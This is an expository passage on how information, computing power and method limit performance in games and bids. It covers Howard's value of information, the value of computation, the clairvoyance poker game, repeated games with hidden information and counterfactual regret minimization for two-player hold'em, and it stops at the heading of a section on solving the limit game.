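# Information and computing power as limits on intelligence in games and other strategic settings

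## What information, computing power and intelligence each contribute to a decision

A player who loses a game, or a firm that loses a bid, may have lacked a fact that the other side had, which game theorists call an information asymmetry. The loser may instead have had every relevant fact but too little computing power, meaning too few steps of calculation, to work out what followed from them. Or the loser may have had enough of both but used a poor method for turning facts and calculation into a choice. Decision theory, which studies choice under uncertainty, and game theory, which studies choice against other choosers, provide ways to distinguish these shortages and measure their effects. The distinction matters in a dispute about how far a much more intelligent system could outdo people in games, markets and negotiations, since extra intelligence makes up for some of these shortages but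 not others.

Three small tasks show the difference between information, computing power and intelligence. In the first, someone tosses a fair coin, covers it with a hand and asks another person to guess which side is up. The guesser is missing one piece of information, and a mathematician with a supercomputer will guess no better than a child.

The second task is to factor a 600-digit number, the product of two primes of about 300 digits each. No information is missing, because the number itself determines the answer. But the obvious procedure, trying one divisor after another, could take around 10<sup>300</sup> trials, and a machine that made a trillion trillion trials a second would need more than 10<sup>268</sup> years. Mathematicians have far faster procedures, but no existing computer can factor a number this large even with those.

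The third task is to find the largest number that divides two given 600-digit numbers. Trying divisors is as hopeless as before. Euclid's procedure, more than two thousand years old, divides the larger number by the smaller, then repeats with the smaller number and the remainder until the remainder is zero. It needs at most about 3,000 divisions, which a laptop finishes in well under a second. Both attempts use the same facts and the same machine, so the whole difference comes from the method.

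### Uncertainty about the world and about what follows from known facts

The person calling the coin faces factual uncertainty, because two states of the world fit everything she knows. The person factoring the number faces logical uncertainty, because only one answer fits what he knows but he has not worked it out. Until he does, he can sensibly treat the answer as a matter of chance. Large primes end in 1, 3, 7 or 9 about equally often, so for him an even-money bet that the smaller factor ends in 1 or 3 is as fair as a bet on the coin.

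Unlimited computation would settle the second bet but not the first. Calculation works out what follows from the information a reasoner already has, and if that information is consistent with both heads and tails, so is everything that follows from it. Calculation can still get the probability right, which may help a good deal in a card game. Careful analysis of an opponent's past bets might turn a vague hunch about the hidden cards into a well-founded 70%, but no amount of further analysis of the same bets would turn that 70% into certainty.

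Whether a problem is limited by missing information or by computation depends on which facts the reasoner has. Given a detailed enough film of the coin toss, a physicist could in principle compute how the coin landed, so the bet would be limited by computation instead of information. Finding a cryptographic secret can also be limited by either, depending on whether public facts determine the secret.

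### What a fact is worth

Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford University, set out the standard way to price a fact in 1966, in "Information Value Theory", a paper that Howard and Matheson (1984) later included in their *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*. The value of information is the expected payoff of the best action after a signal, minus the expected payoff of the best action without it:

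$$\text{VOI} = \mathbb{E}_s\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,x)\mid s]\Big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,x)]$$

Here *x* is the unknown state of the world, *a* the action, *u* the payoff and *s* the signal. The first term is the expected payoff from the best action given each possible signal, averaged over all the signals. Each signal is weighted by its prior probability because the buyer must decide what to pay before seeing it.

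A player who bets $1 at even money on a coin hidden under a hand wins $1 half the time and loses $1 half the time, whichever side they call, so the expected payoff is zero. Peeking at the coin first guarantees a $1 win, so the peek is worth $1. A glimpse that is right 75% of the time raises the expected payoff to $0.75 − $0.25, so it is worth 50 cents. A signal that could not change the player's call would be worth nothing, however surprising it was.

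This value differs from "information" in communications engineering, which depends only on probabilities. The result of a covered coin toss carries one bit whether the bet is a dollar or a house. Howard thought that attempts to use the engineers' measure outside communications had mostly failed because it ignores what is at stake. Researchers are still studying how the two quantities are related, and *Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) sets out to characterize exactly when gaining information and improving a decision coincide.

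Howard's own example was a company bidding for a contract. With the unit set at $1 million, its cost of doing the work is equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and $1 million, and its lowest rival's bid anywhere between zero and $2 million. The company wins if it bids lower. Its best bid is $1.25 million, for an expected profit of $281,250. Learning its own cost would add $10,417 to that profit. Learning the rival's bid would add $281,250, 27 times as much, although that bid's range is only twice as wide. Howard's explanation is that the company can do more with the rival's figure. If it knows that figure, it can choose whether to win, by bidding just under it or staying out. If it knows only its own cost, it can avoid unprofitable bids but has no control over what the rival bids. Learning both facts is worth $302,083, more than the sum of their separate values, so the value of a fact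 can depend on what else the decider knows.

The example treats the rival's bid as fixed, but real opponents may react to the spying. *On the Concept of the Value of Information in Competitive Situations* builds this complication into the theory. In the coin bet, suppose the other bettor, for fun, pays $1.10 on a correct call and collects $1 on a wrong one, so the caller expects to gain 5 cents. If he sees her peek, he withdraws the offer, and the peek has cost her 5 cents. Free information can therefore hurt a player whose opponent knows what she has learned, though it never hurts a lone decider, who can ignore it.

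All these figures also assume that only the average amount of money matters. Two common measures of the value of information for decision-makers who dislike risk are the rise in expected utility and the highest price worth paying for the information. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* advises against using the first to compare different decisions.

### What a calculation is worth

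Two years after Howard's paper, his colleague James Matheson applied the same formula to analysis, using the same bid. In his example, a complete analysis of the company's cost would show whether it leaned low or high, but not its exact value. This would raise expected profit by $3,472, a third of what knowing the exact cost would be worth, for an assumed fee of $3,000. Simulating the analysis on a computer gave a larger gain after fees, since three random samples added $2,270 and cost $1,450. A fourth sample would have cost more than it added. Matheson's "analysis" combines two of the inputs, because it includes both asking experts for data and calculating, but the same accounting works for either.

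I. J. Good, a British mathematician, independently proposed the idea in 1968 as a way to control search in chess, as Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, recount. Search here means calculation during play that examines possible continuations before choosing a move. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald later gave the idea its usual form. The value of a computation, in the definition of theirs that *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) restates, is the expected improvement in the decision from doing the computation and continuing optimally afterwards, minus its cost. Stopping has a value of zero, so a reasoner should go on thinking as long as some computation has a positive value. For someone who will act right after one more computation *c*, with result *r*, the definition reduces to

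$$\text{VOC}(c) = \mathbb{E}_r\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,x)\mid r]\Big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,x)] - \text{cost}(c)$$

This is Howard's formula with a penalty subtracted. The source of the information also differs. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) contrasts Howard's external information with internal information, which comes from thinking.

An ideal reasoner, one that already sees every consequence of what it knows, gains nothing from internal news. It knows *r* before doing the computation, so the first two terms are equal and the value before costs is zero. In the bet on the smaller prime factor, an ordinary bettor would gain up to $1 from factoring the number, less the cost of the work. The ideal reasoner already knows the digit, so it would gain nothing from factoring. It would still pay up to $1 to see the coin hidden under the hand.

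The value of computation can be hard to estimate, because several computations together can often change a decision that a single one cannot. Suppose a player knows that move A wins 70% of the time but knows nothing about move B, so that any winning rate seems equally likely. She can simulate games that start with B. In the model that Hay and colleagues use, one simulated win raises her estimate for B from 50% to 67%, which is still below A, so a rule that considers only the next simulation would have her stop. Two wins in a row would raise the estimate to 75%. That happens one time in three and gains 5 percentage points, so simulating B once, and again if it wins, adds about 1.7 points for an average of one and a half simulations. This plan is worthwhile if the effort of each simulation is equivalent to a loss of less than about 1.1 points. Hay and colleagues note that the one-step rule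 tends to stop too early.

They also proved that the average number of computations worth running never exceeds the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. If each computation costs a cent, at most 100 are worth running on average for a $1 bet. But finding the best computation to run next is itself a computation, and in general an intractable one, so real programs rely on approximations.

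### Terms for contests, with rock-paper-scissors

Rock-paper-scissors, played for a stake of 1 per round, is a zero-sum game because one player gains whatever the other loses. An article on poker programs in Communications of the ACM uses it to show why a fixed choice fails. "Always rock" loses to "always paper", which loses to "always scissors". A player can avoid this weakness with a mixed strategy, which chooses among actions at random with set probabilities. Playing each action with probability one third guarantees an average payoff of zero against any opponent, and no strategy can guarantee more. In a two-player zero-sum game, a strategy that guarantees a player the best possible average payoff is an equilibrium strategy. The average payoff when both players use one is the value of the game, which is zero for rock-paper-scissors.

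Exploitability measures how much worse a strategy does against its most damaging opponent than an equilibrium strategy would. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each loses on average to an opponent who always plays paper. The opponent wins 50% of rounds, loses 25% and ties the rest, so the player's exploitability is 0.25 per round. A player who always chooses rock has an exploitability of 1.

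To win that 0.25, the opponent needs to know that the player favors rock. An opponent model is a description of how a particular player, or type of player, tends to play. The equilibrium strategy requires no such model and cannot lose on average, but it also wins nothing on average from a player who favors rock. Always playing paper wins 0.25 a round against that player, but anyone who notices the pattern can exploit it completely.

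Chess and Go players usually measure strength with Elo ratings. The difference between two players' ratings predicts their average score against each other, with a draw counting as half a win. A lead of 100 points predicts a score of about 64%, and a lead of 400 about 91%.

### Varying one input at a time

We can find which shortage decided an outcome by raising one input, holding the others fixed, and seeing whether the outcome changes. Against an opponent who picks rock, paper and scissors at random with equal chances, a player averages zero whether they have unlimited computing power or cannot calculate at all. If the player sees the opponent's hand a moment early, the average rises to 1, so information is the only shortage in that contest. Against the opponent who favors rock, a player with a record of past rounds and a simple method of counting them averages 0.25, and more computing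 power does not raise that average.

Computing power can be decisive in the same sense. *Computational Asymmetry in Strategic Bayesian Networks* (Benthall and Chuang, 2018) presents games that are symmetric except for how much the players can compute. In one, both players receive the same long string of random 0s and 1s and try to state how many 1s it contains. If only one player is correct, that player takes the prize, and if both are correct, they split it. One player's computing time can grow with the length of the string, which is enough to count the 1s. The other must answer within a fixed time, however long the string is. For a string of 100 digits, a player who guesses 50 is right about 8% of the time, so the player who can count collects about 96% of the prize on average. The weaker player cannot read all the data in time, so a shortage of computing power works here much like a shortage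 of facts.

Their second game removes that overlap. Chance draws a symmetric zero-sum game, and both players can read its whole payoff table, but only one can reliably compute an equilibrium strategy. The other cannot even reliably find a best reply to that strategy. Benthall and Chuang prove that the stronger player's average payoff is above zero. The proof needs the weaker player to err on only some tables, so it does not establish the size of the advantage, which could be tiny.

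The result of such a test depends on the levels of the other inputs. A computer a thousand times faster makes no practical difference to someone looking for the greatest common divisor of two 600-digit numbers by testing possible divisors one by one, and someone using Euclid's procedure hardly needs it. Howard's bidder would gain more from learning its own cost if it already knew the rival's bid.

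"Raw intelligence" is harder to test this way because it is unclear what to hold fixed. In a program, an experimenter can keep the number of steps constant and change the method. Hay and colleagues did roughly this for Go by replacing the rule that picks which line of play to simulate next, and the new rules beat the standard ones. *Learning to select computations* (2017) treats this efficient use of limited computation as an essential part of intelligence, which would make much of intelligence a matter of method. But methods also come from earlier computation. A chess master who sees the right move at a glance seems to calculate very little, though she needed years of practice to be able to do so. Whether her skill reflects great computing power or an excellent method depends on whether those years count. It is similarly unclear which of the two is lacking when someone fails to factor the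 600-digit number, because nobody has ruled out a fast procedure for ordinary computers.

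## A poker bet against an opponent who sees both hands

The clairvoyance game is a simplified form of poker in which one of the two players knows who will win. The pot starts at *P*. The informed player is equally likely to hold the winning or the losing hand, and her opponent knows only these odds. She may check (bet nothing), in which case the better hand takes the pot, or bet a fixed amount *B*. If she bets, he may fold and give her the pot, or call by putting in *B* himself, in which case the better hand takes everything. Bill Chen and Jerrod Ankenman analyzed the game in *The Mathematics of Poker* (2006), and Ganzfried sketches their argument in *Observable Perfect Equilibrium* (2022).

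Players can get into nearly this position without spying. Ferguson and Ferguson, in *The Endgame in Poker*, describe a hand of five-card stud, in which each player has four cards face up and one face down. One player shows a five, a six, a seven and an eight, and the other shows two kings, a three and a two. If the first player's hidden card is a four or a nine, she has a straight and wins. With any other card she loses, whatever her opponent has face down. She therefore knows who has the better hand, while he can only estimate the probability that she has the straight.

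### The best bluffing and calling rates

The informed player should bet with a winning hand, since a bet wins at least the pot and may win *B* more. In equilibrium, she bluffs with a losing hand just often enough that the uninformed player expects the same payoff from calling as from folding. He calls just often enough that she expects the same payoff from bluffing with a losing hand as from not betting it.

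Suppose he calls a proportion *c* of her bets. A bluff wins *P* when he folds and loses *B* when he calls, while checking a losing hand wins nothing. Bluffing and checking pay the same when *P*(1 − *c*) = *Bc*, so

$$c = \frac{P}{P+B}$$

If he called less often than this, she could profit by bluffing with every losing hand. If he called more often, she could stop bluffing and collect more from her winning hands.

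Now suppose she bluffs with a proportion *b* of her losing hands. For every winning hand she bets, she makes *b* bluffs on average. By calling, he wins *P* + *B* against a bluff and loses *B* against a winning hand, and by folding he wins nothing. Calling and folding pay the same when *b*(*P* + *B*) = *B*, so

$$b = \frac{B}{P+B}$$

At these rates her losing hands earn nothing on average, whether she bluffs or checks. Her winning hands earn the pot, plus *B* whenever he calls. Since she has a winning hand half the time, her average is

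$$\frac{1}{2}\left(P + \frac{P}{P+B}\,B\right) = \frac{P}{2} + \frac{PB}{2(P+B)}$$

A plain showdown, with no betting, would give her *P*/2. The second term is therefore what her knowledge gains her and costs her opponent.

With $100 in the pot and a bet of $100, the player who sees both hands bluffs with half of her losing hands, and her opponent calls half of her bets. She averages $75, and he averages $25 instead of the $50 that a showdown would give him. He loses this quarter of the pot only because he lacks information. He already plays perfectly, since no other calling rate does better, and the calculation takes a few lines of algebra, so a faster computer would not help him.

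In *Game Theory for Humans*, a 2015 lecture at MIT, the professional poker player Matt Hawrilenko turns the game into one played with a coin. Both players put in a dollar, and only one of them sees the toss. That player has the winning hand if the coin comes up heads. The only bet allowed is a dollar. By the formulas, the player who sees the coin should bluff on a third of the tails, and the other player should call two thirds of the bets. Seeing the coin is then worth about 33 cents a round.

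### What skill adds on each side

The uninformed player can still lose more than he has to. If the informed player knows his calling rate *c* and plays her best response to it, he loses the larger of *cB*/2 and *P*(1 − *c*)/2. She gets the first amount by never bluffing, because she wins an extra *B* each time he calls one of her winning hands. She gets the second by betting every hand. His calls then win as much from her bluffs as they lose to her winning hands, so his net loss comes from the pots he gives up by folding the better hand.

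With a $100 pot and a $100 bet, a player who always calls or always folds loses $50 a hand to an informed opponent who adapts. Calling three quarters of the time reduces the loss to $37.50, and calling half the time, the best rate, reduces it to $25. Skill can therefore save the habitual caller $25 a hand, but he still loses the other $25 because he doesn't know who has the winning hand.

The informed player also needs skill in choosing how often to bluff. If her opponent knows her bluffing rate and adapts to it, her gain is the smaller of *bP*/2 and *B*(1 − *b*)/2. When Hawrilenko asked his audience how to answer a player who bets every heads and no tails, someone replied that the opponent would fold to every bet. Such a player wins the pot exactly when she would have won a showdown, so she gains nothing from her knowledge. She also gains nothing if she bluffs with every losing hand, because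 her opponent then calls every bet. In the $100 game, she gains $12.50 if she bluffs with a quarter of her losing hands, and $25 if she bluffs at the best rate.

If he does not notice that she never bluffs and keeps calling half of her bets, he still loses $25 a hand, because at that calling rate a bluff earns her the same as a check. In equilibrium, then, the bluffs make no money themselves. They make it costly for him to stop calling, so he sometimes calls when she has the winning hand.

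Her gain also depends on his knowing less than she does, and it is zero when both players have the same information. If both see both hands, he calls every bluff and folds to every winning hand. If neither sees the hands, he should always call, because folding would give up his half share of the pot, and a called bet of *B* is an even gamble.

### Bigger bets and further rounds

The informed player can extract more when the bet is larger. The losses below are percentages of the pot, and the last column assumes she has noticed that he always calls.

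| Size of bet | Losing hands she bluffs with | Bets he calls | His loss with perfect play | His loss if he always calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the pot | 33% | 67% | 17% | 25% |
| The pot | 50% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Twice the pot | 67% | 33% | 33% | 100% |
| Ten times the pot | 91% | 9% | 45% | 500% |

As the bet grows, his loss under perfect play approaches half the pot but never reaches it. He calls so rarely that she takes nearly every pot, including almost all of those in which he had the better hand. Folding every time would cost him exactly half the pot, so he can lose more than that only by calling too often. *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* (2015) points out that the solution holds at any bet size, so it would be right to bet 1,000,000 to win a pot of 1. The habitual caller's loss has no upper limit, so the value of skill keeps growing with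 the bet while the value of the missing fact levels off.

If the informed player can choose her bet size, she should bet the maximum with both kinds of hand. Ferguson and Ferguson credit this result to an unpublished 1976 paper by Cutler. They warn that varying the bet with the hand is dangerous, because the opponent may be able to infer the hand from the bet.

Ganzfried considers a game with a pot of 1 and a maximum bet of 2, in which the informed player mistakenly bets only 1. Because she should never make this bet, equilibrium allows her opponent to call it at any rate from one half to two thirds. Ganzfried proposes a stricter standard that selects five ninths. At that rate, the small bet earns her a ninth of the pot less than her best play, whichever hand she holds. The uninformed player can therefore win back some of his loss, but only if she makes a mistake.

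The informed player's chance of having the winning hand, *q*, need not be 50–50 either. Ferguson and Ferguson show that the best calling rate is still *P*/(*P* + *B*) as long as *q* is below (*P* + *B*)/(*P* + 2*B*), which is two thirds for a pot-sized bet. Above that level he should fold every time. Her bluffing rate becomes *B*/(*P* + *B*) multiplied by *q*/(1 − *q*). Friedman's *Optimal Bluffing Strategies in Poker* (1971) considers a player who appears to have the winning hand a quarter of the time. With pot-sized bets, that player should bluff one time in six.

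With pot-sized bets, she gains *qP*/2 over a showdown when *q* is at most 2/3, and (1 − *q*)*P* when it is higher. The gain peaks at a third of the pot, when *q* is 2/3. Knowing the outcome helps her little if she nearly always loses, because she has few winning hands to bet and so can bluff only rarely. If she nearly always wins, it adds little because a showdown would already give her most of the pot.

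Poker players know *P*/(*P* + *B*) as the minimum defense frequency, and many treat it as a general rule. *Most Important Fundamental Rule of Poker Strategy* (2019) shows that the rule fails in the extreme case where a player is certain to have the worse hand and so should never call. The paper also solves 100,000 random games with pot-sized bets, where the best calling rate tends to fall as the bettor's advantage in cards grows.

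A second round of betting makes the informed player's advantage much larger. Suppose the chances are again even and the pot is $100, but she can bet again if he calls, with each bet equal to the pot at the time. She makes the first bet with every hand. If he calls, the pot becomes $300 and he faces the original game at three times the stakes, in which perfect play gives him a quarter of the pot, or $75. He would be paying $100 for a position worth $75, so he should fold. She then takes the whole $100, for a gain of $50. Not knowing her hand therefore costs him half the pot even if he plays perfectly, compared with a quarter when only one bet is possible. Ferguson and Ferguson's general solution confirms that, with two pot-sized bets, he should fold to the first whenever her chance of holding the winning hand is above four ninths.

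Real poker differs from these models. Ferguson and Ferguson note that two players would rarely agree on the chance that one of them has the winning hand, and that the caller can infer something about that chance from his own hidden cards. A player may also give away his hand by hesitating. The equilibrium calculation assumes that a player knows his opponent is informed, but he may face a cheat whose extra information he does not suspect.

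Even so, a player can use the calling rule at the table. Hawrilenko's example is a hand from the World Series of Poker in which he held two aces and a stronger player bet 1,080,000 chips into a pot of 720,000. The bet was one and a half times the pot, so he needed to call with 40% of the hands that could beat a bluff. He listed the hands he would have played the same way up to that point and ranked them from best to worst. The aces were about 62% of the way down the list, outside the top 40%, so under the rule he should fold. He didn't need to estimate how often this opponent bluffed.

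### When more information can and cannot hurt

A more accurate signal never lowers a player's value in a two-player zero-sum game. The argument uses a method of comparing signals that the American statistician David Blackwell worked out in the early 1950s. One signal is at least as informative as another if someone who has the first could imitate the second by adding random noise. For example, someone who has seen a covered coin could imitate a glimpse that is right 75% of the time by misreporting the coin at random one time in four. Blackwell proved that a signal passes this test exactly when it is at least as valuable as the other to every lone decision-maker, whatever the stakes.

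Many pairs of signals cannot be ranked this way. Howard's bidder could not use knowledge of its own cost to imitate knowledge of the rival's bid, or the reverse, so which is worth more depends on the payoffs.

In a zero-sum game, a better signal never lowers the value a player can guarantee herself. She can add noise to recreate the worse signal and play the strategy she would have used with it. That strategy still guarantees her the old value, even if her opponent knows that her signal has improved, and she may be able to secure more by using the better signal directly.

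Suppose the informed player in the $100 game gets only a glimpse that tells her, with 75% accuracy, whether her hand will win, and her opponent knows this. In equilibrium she bets every hand that looks like a winner and a fifth of those that look like losers, and he calls 60% of her bets. She averages $70, so the glimpse is worth $20, four fifths of the $25 that certain knowledge is worth. When a lone bettor guessed a covered coin for a dollar, a glimpse of the same quality was worth only half as much as a full peek. Certainty adds only $5 in the poker game because her opponent has to respond to bets that mix strong and weak hands in either case.

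The guarantee depends on the players' interests being directly opposed. In the previous section, a bettor withdrew a generous offer when he saw his opponent peek. He was betting partly for fun, so his loss was not simply her gain. The stakes are larger for two farmers who each have a crop worth $100. They know that a flood will destroy one of the two crops, and that each crop is equally likely to be lost. Both dislike risk, so they agree to share the surviving crop, which gives each of them $50 for certain.

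Now suppose that, before they sign, one farmer reads a survey that reveals which field will flood, and her neighbor knows she has read it. She would sign only if the flood were coming to her field, so he takes her willingness to sign as proof that his own crop is safe, and he refuses. Without the agreement, she faces an even chance of $100 or nothing before she opens the survey. If she values money by its square root, a common way to represent dislike of risk, that gamble is worth as much to her as a certain $25. Being known to be informed therefore costs her half of the $50 that the agreement was worth to her.

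Reading the survey would have helped her if her neighbor had no idea she had read it. She could have signed only when her own field was due to flood, for an average of $75. It hurts her because he knows she has read it, which changes what he is willing to do. In a zero-sum game he can also change what he does, but he cannot reduce what her old strategy guaranteed.

### Using the same secret many times

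In the clairvoyance game, the informed player gets a new secret with each deal. She can expect to gain $25 per hand, or $2,500 over a hundred hands. A secret that stays the same from round to round is harder to profit from, because using it may reveal it.

Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler developed the theory of this problem in the 1960s, in reports for the United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. In their model, chance picks one of several zero-sum games, which the players then play repeatedly. Only one player learns which game it is. Both see every action, but the uninformed player does not see the payoffs. *Efficient Strategy Computation in Zero-Sum Asymmetric Repeated Games* (Li and Shamma, 2017) gives the practical example of an attacker jamming a wireless network, who may see which channel the network uses without being able to measure how much data gets through.

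One of Aumann and Maschler's examples has two equally likely states. The informed player chooses a row, her opponent chooses a column, and he pays her the number where they meet:

$$\text{State 1: }\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad\text{State 2: }\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

If they play once, she should choose the top row in state 1 and the bottom row in state 2. Her opponent can do no better than choose each column half the time, so she earns 1/2 on average. But if they play again, he can infer the state from her first move. From then on he will choose the right-hand column in state 1 and the left-hand column in state 2, and she will earn nothing more.

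She can instead act as though she did not know the state and choose each row half the time. She then earns 1/4 per round on average, and she can keep doing so indefinitely because he learns nothing from her moves. Both plans earn a total of 1/2 over two rounds, but over a hundred rounds ignoring the secret earns 25, while using it at once still earns only 1/2. She can do slightly better by ignoring the secret for 99 rounds and using it in the last, for a total of 25.25. Her knowledge then adds only a quarter of a point over a hundred rounds, the same as it would add in one. Informed traders who hide their knowledge from a market face the same trade-off.

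The choice is not always between using a secret fully and ignoring it. Aumann and Maschler proved that, in a very long game, the informed player can do as well as possible by deciding at the start how much to reveal and then revealing nothing further. Another well-known example from the theory shows why she might reveal only part. There are again two equally likely states, but her opponent now has three columns:

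$$\text{State 1: }\begin{pmatrix}4&0&2\\4&0&-2\end{pmatrix}\qquad\text{State 2: }\begin{pmatrix}0&4&-2\\0&4&2\end{pmatrix}$$

She averages zero whether she reveals the state or reveals nothing. If she reveals it, he chooses the column where her payoff is zero, which is the middle one in state 1 and the left-hand one in state 2. If she reveals nothing, he chooses the right-hand column, where her gains in one state cancel her losses in the other.

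She does better by choosing a row at random at the start and staying with it. She picks the top row with probability 3/4 in state 1 and 1/4 in state 2. If her opponent sees the top row, he can infer that state 1 has probability 3/4. He then loses an average of 3 per round if he plays the left-hand column and 1 if he plays either of the others. If he sees the bottom row, he can infer that state 2 has probability 3/4, and his best choice again loses an average of 1 per round. She therefore earns an average of 1 per round for as long as they play, even though he knows how she chose the row and infers the correct probabilities from it.

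A bluff in the clairvoyance game works in much the same way. Before a pot-sized bet, the opponent thinks the informed player has a 50% chance of holding the winning hand. After the bet, he raises his estimate to two thirds. At that probability, calling and folding have the same expected value, so the information he gains from the bet doesn't help him choose between them.

Kartik and Nayyar (2019), in *Upper and Lower Values in Zero-sum Stochastic Games with Asymmetric Information*, extend part of this theory to games in which the state changes over time, both players can influence it, and one player knows everything the other knows and more. They prove that such a game still has a value, and that the better-informed player has an equilibrium strategy based on her private information and the belief that anyone, including her opponent, could form from the public record.

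The single bet required only two fractions, but a player with a valuable secret may need a good deal of calculation to get the most from it over many rounds, so computing power can become a limit. In a game of *N* rounds in which the informed player has two actions, there are 2<sup>*N*−1</sup> possible records of her moves before the last round. For 50 rounds, that is more than 500 trillion. Li and Shamma prove that both players can ignore the uninformed player's past moves when they plan, since those moves reveal nothing about the state. This shrinks the calculation considerably, but the number of records still grows exponentially with the number of rounds. For games that never end, in which later payoffs count for less, Li and Shamma solve a shortened version instead, and the error shrinks exponentially as that version gets longer.

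### Repeated games in which both players can gain

*Is Knowledge Power?* (Ananthakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2024) examines whether an informed player's advantage lasts when the repeated game is not zero-sum. Chance again draws a game, which the players then play repeatedly. Each player receives a signal that identifies the game correctly with some probability and is otherwise a random draw from the possible games. Each then chooses an algorithm, a rule for how to act in every round given what has happened so far. The paper looks for pairs of algorithms in equilibrium, where neither player could gain in the long run by switching to another algorithm.

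The benchmark for success is a player's Stackelberg value, the most that a player who knows the game could earn by committing to a strategy in advance and letting the other player choose the best reply. It is demanding because it assumes the player has both full knowledge and the advantage of moving first.

A player who knows the game for certain can always reach this benchmark in some equilibrium. She plays her best commitment strategy in every round, and her opponent uses a learning algorithm that adjusts its choices according to the payoffs it receives. He gradually settles on the best reply to her strategy, so he gains nothing by switching. She gains nothing by switching either, because earlier work showed that no strategy can earn more than the Stackelberg value against this kind of learner in the long run.

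Her partly informed opponent has no such assurance. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues construct pairs of games in which no equilibrium gives him his benchmark on average, however many rounds they play. Such pairs exist even when his signal is right 99.9% of the time. His payoffs are the same in both games, so he cannot tell the games apart from what he earns and would have to learn from her behavior. But whichever game they are in, she prefers the outcome that he would choose in one of the two, so she does better to act as if they were always playing that one.

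In a variant of the construction, there is an equilibrium in which he learns from her moves which game he is in but still falls short of the benchmark. If he tried to use this knowledge to get his preferred outcome, she would have reason to switch to an algorithm that taught him less. If he instead learns which game he is in from an outside source that she cannot influence, he can attain the benchmark in equilibrium. A fact can therefore be worth more to a player who learns it independently than to one who infers it from an opponent's moves.

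The advantage is much less secure when neither player is certain of the game. In one example, the player with the weaker signal can choose an action that pays him between 1 and 2 in one game and between 3 and 7 in the other, so a single round tells him which game they are playing. The player with the better signal has the same payoffs in both games, so she learns nothing from hers and now knows less than he does. In games with this feature, the player who began with less information can reach his benchmark in equilibrium while the one who began with more cannot reach hers. The researchers show that for any two signals that fall short of certainty, either player can be the one who fails to reach the benchmark, depending on the game.

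These results show what can happen in specially constructed games, but not how often it happens. They conflict less than they might seem to with earlier studies in which an uninformed player learned to reach the Stackelberg value. In those studies the opponent usually replied to each move without planning ahead, and so gave away information that a more far-sighted player would have kept back. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues place no limit on the players' computing power, and leave open how a limit would change the results. They note that real players might find it hard even to check that two algorithms are in equilibrium.

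## Two-player Texas hold'em: what computing power bought

In two-player Texas hold'em, both players have the same amount of information, unlike in the clairvoyance game, where one player knew more. Each receives two private cards, and five shared cards then appear face up in three stages. The players bet before the first stage and after each one, and they swap seats after every hand. Each always knows two cards that the other does not, so a difference in information cannot explain why one player keeps winning over many thousands of hands. The usual explanation is a better method or more computing power.

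Researchers have studied the limit and no-limit forms of the game. The limit form fixes the size of each bet and has about 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> decision points, each a combination of a player's own cards, the shared cards and the bets so far. In the no-limit form, a player can bet any amount up to all of their chips, and there are more than 10<sup>160</sup> decision points. The same cards are hidden in both forms, so the no-limit game is harder only because it takes more calculation.

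### Counterfactual regret minimization

Most of the strongest poker programs rely on counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues introduced in 2007 in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*. The program repeatedly plays against itself. After each pass, it calculates the regret for each action at every decision point, which is how much more the player would have earned by always taking that action there, with the rest of both strategies unchanged. The program weights this regret by the probability that chance and the opponent would lead the game to that point if the player were trying to reach it, which is why the method is called counterfactual.

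On the next pass, the player chooses each action in proportion to its total positive regret:

$$\sigma(a) = \frac{R^{+}(a)}{\sum_{a'} R^{+}(a')}$$

Here *σ*(*a*) is the probability of action *a*, and *R*<sup>+</sup>(*a*) is the total regret for that action so far, or zero if the total is negative. If no action has positive regret, the player chooses each with equal probability.

The clairvoyance game with a $100 pot and a $100 bet is small enough to work through by hand. On the first pass there are no regrets yet, so the informed player bets half of her winning hands and half of her losing hands, and her opponent calls half of her bets. He therefore faces a winning hand in a quarter of all deals and a bluff in another quarter. A call loses $100 to a winning hand and gains $200 from a bluff, so calling every time would have earned him

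$$\tfrac14(-100) + \tfrac14(200) = 25$$

dollars per deal. Folding every time would have earned nothing, and calling half the time earned $12.50. His regret is thus +12.5 for calling and −12.5 for folding, and on the second pass he calls every bet.

The informed player adjusts too. She now bets all her winning hands, and after the second pass she stops bluffing, because bluffs lose to someone who always calls. His totals don't change on that pass, since calling and folding would have earned the same. On the third pass every bet he calls comes from a winning hand, which costs him $50 per deal, so his regret for folding rises by 50. His totals are now 12.5 for calling and 37.5 for folding, so he calls a quarter of her bets on the fourth pass. Soon he folds so often that bluffing becomes profitable again. She resumes bluffing, and later he goes back to calling.

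The strategies on individual passes can keep swinging like this, but their averages approach equilibrium. Suppose that neither player's regret averages more than one cent per deal. Then no fixed strategy would have earned her more than a cent per deal above her actual average against his play, and the same holds for him. His average strategy therefore holds her to at most her actual average plus a cent. Since one player's gain is the other's loss, her average strategy guarantees her at least that average minus a cent. The value of the game lies between those two amounts, so neither average strategy can be more than two cents per deal worse than an equilibrium strategy.

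Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's overall regret never exceeds the sum of the positive regrets at the separate decision points. A program can therefore work on each point separately instead of comparing whole strategies, of which there are far too many. They also proved that average regret shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of passes, so halving the guaranteed error takes four times as many passes.

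Researchers could not solve the full limit game on their computers, so they grouped similar hands together, which cut the number of decision points to about 57 million. After 2 billion passes, which took four processors less than 14 days, the strategy's exploitability within this simplified game was 0.22 big blinds per 100 hands. The strategy might lose much more to an opponent who could tell the grouped hands apart, and the researchers had no practical way to calculate how much.

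### Solving the limit game

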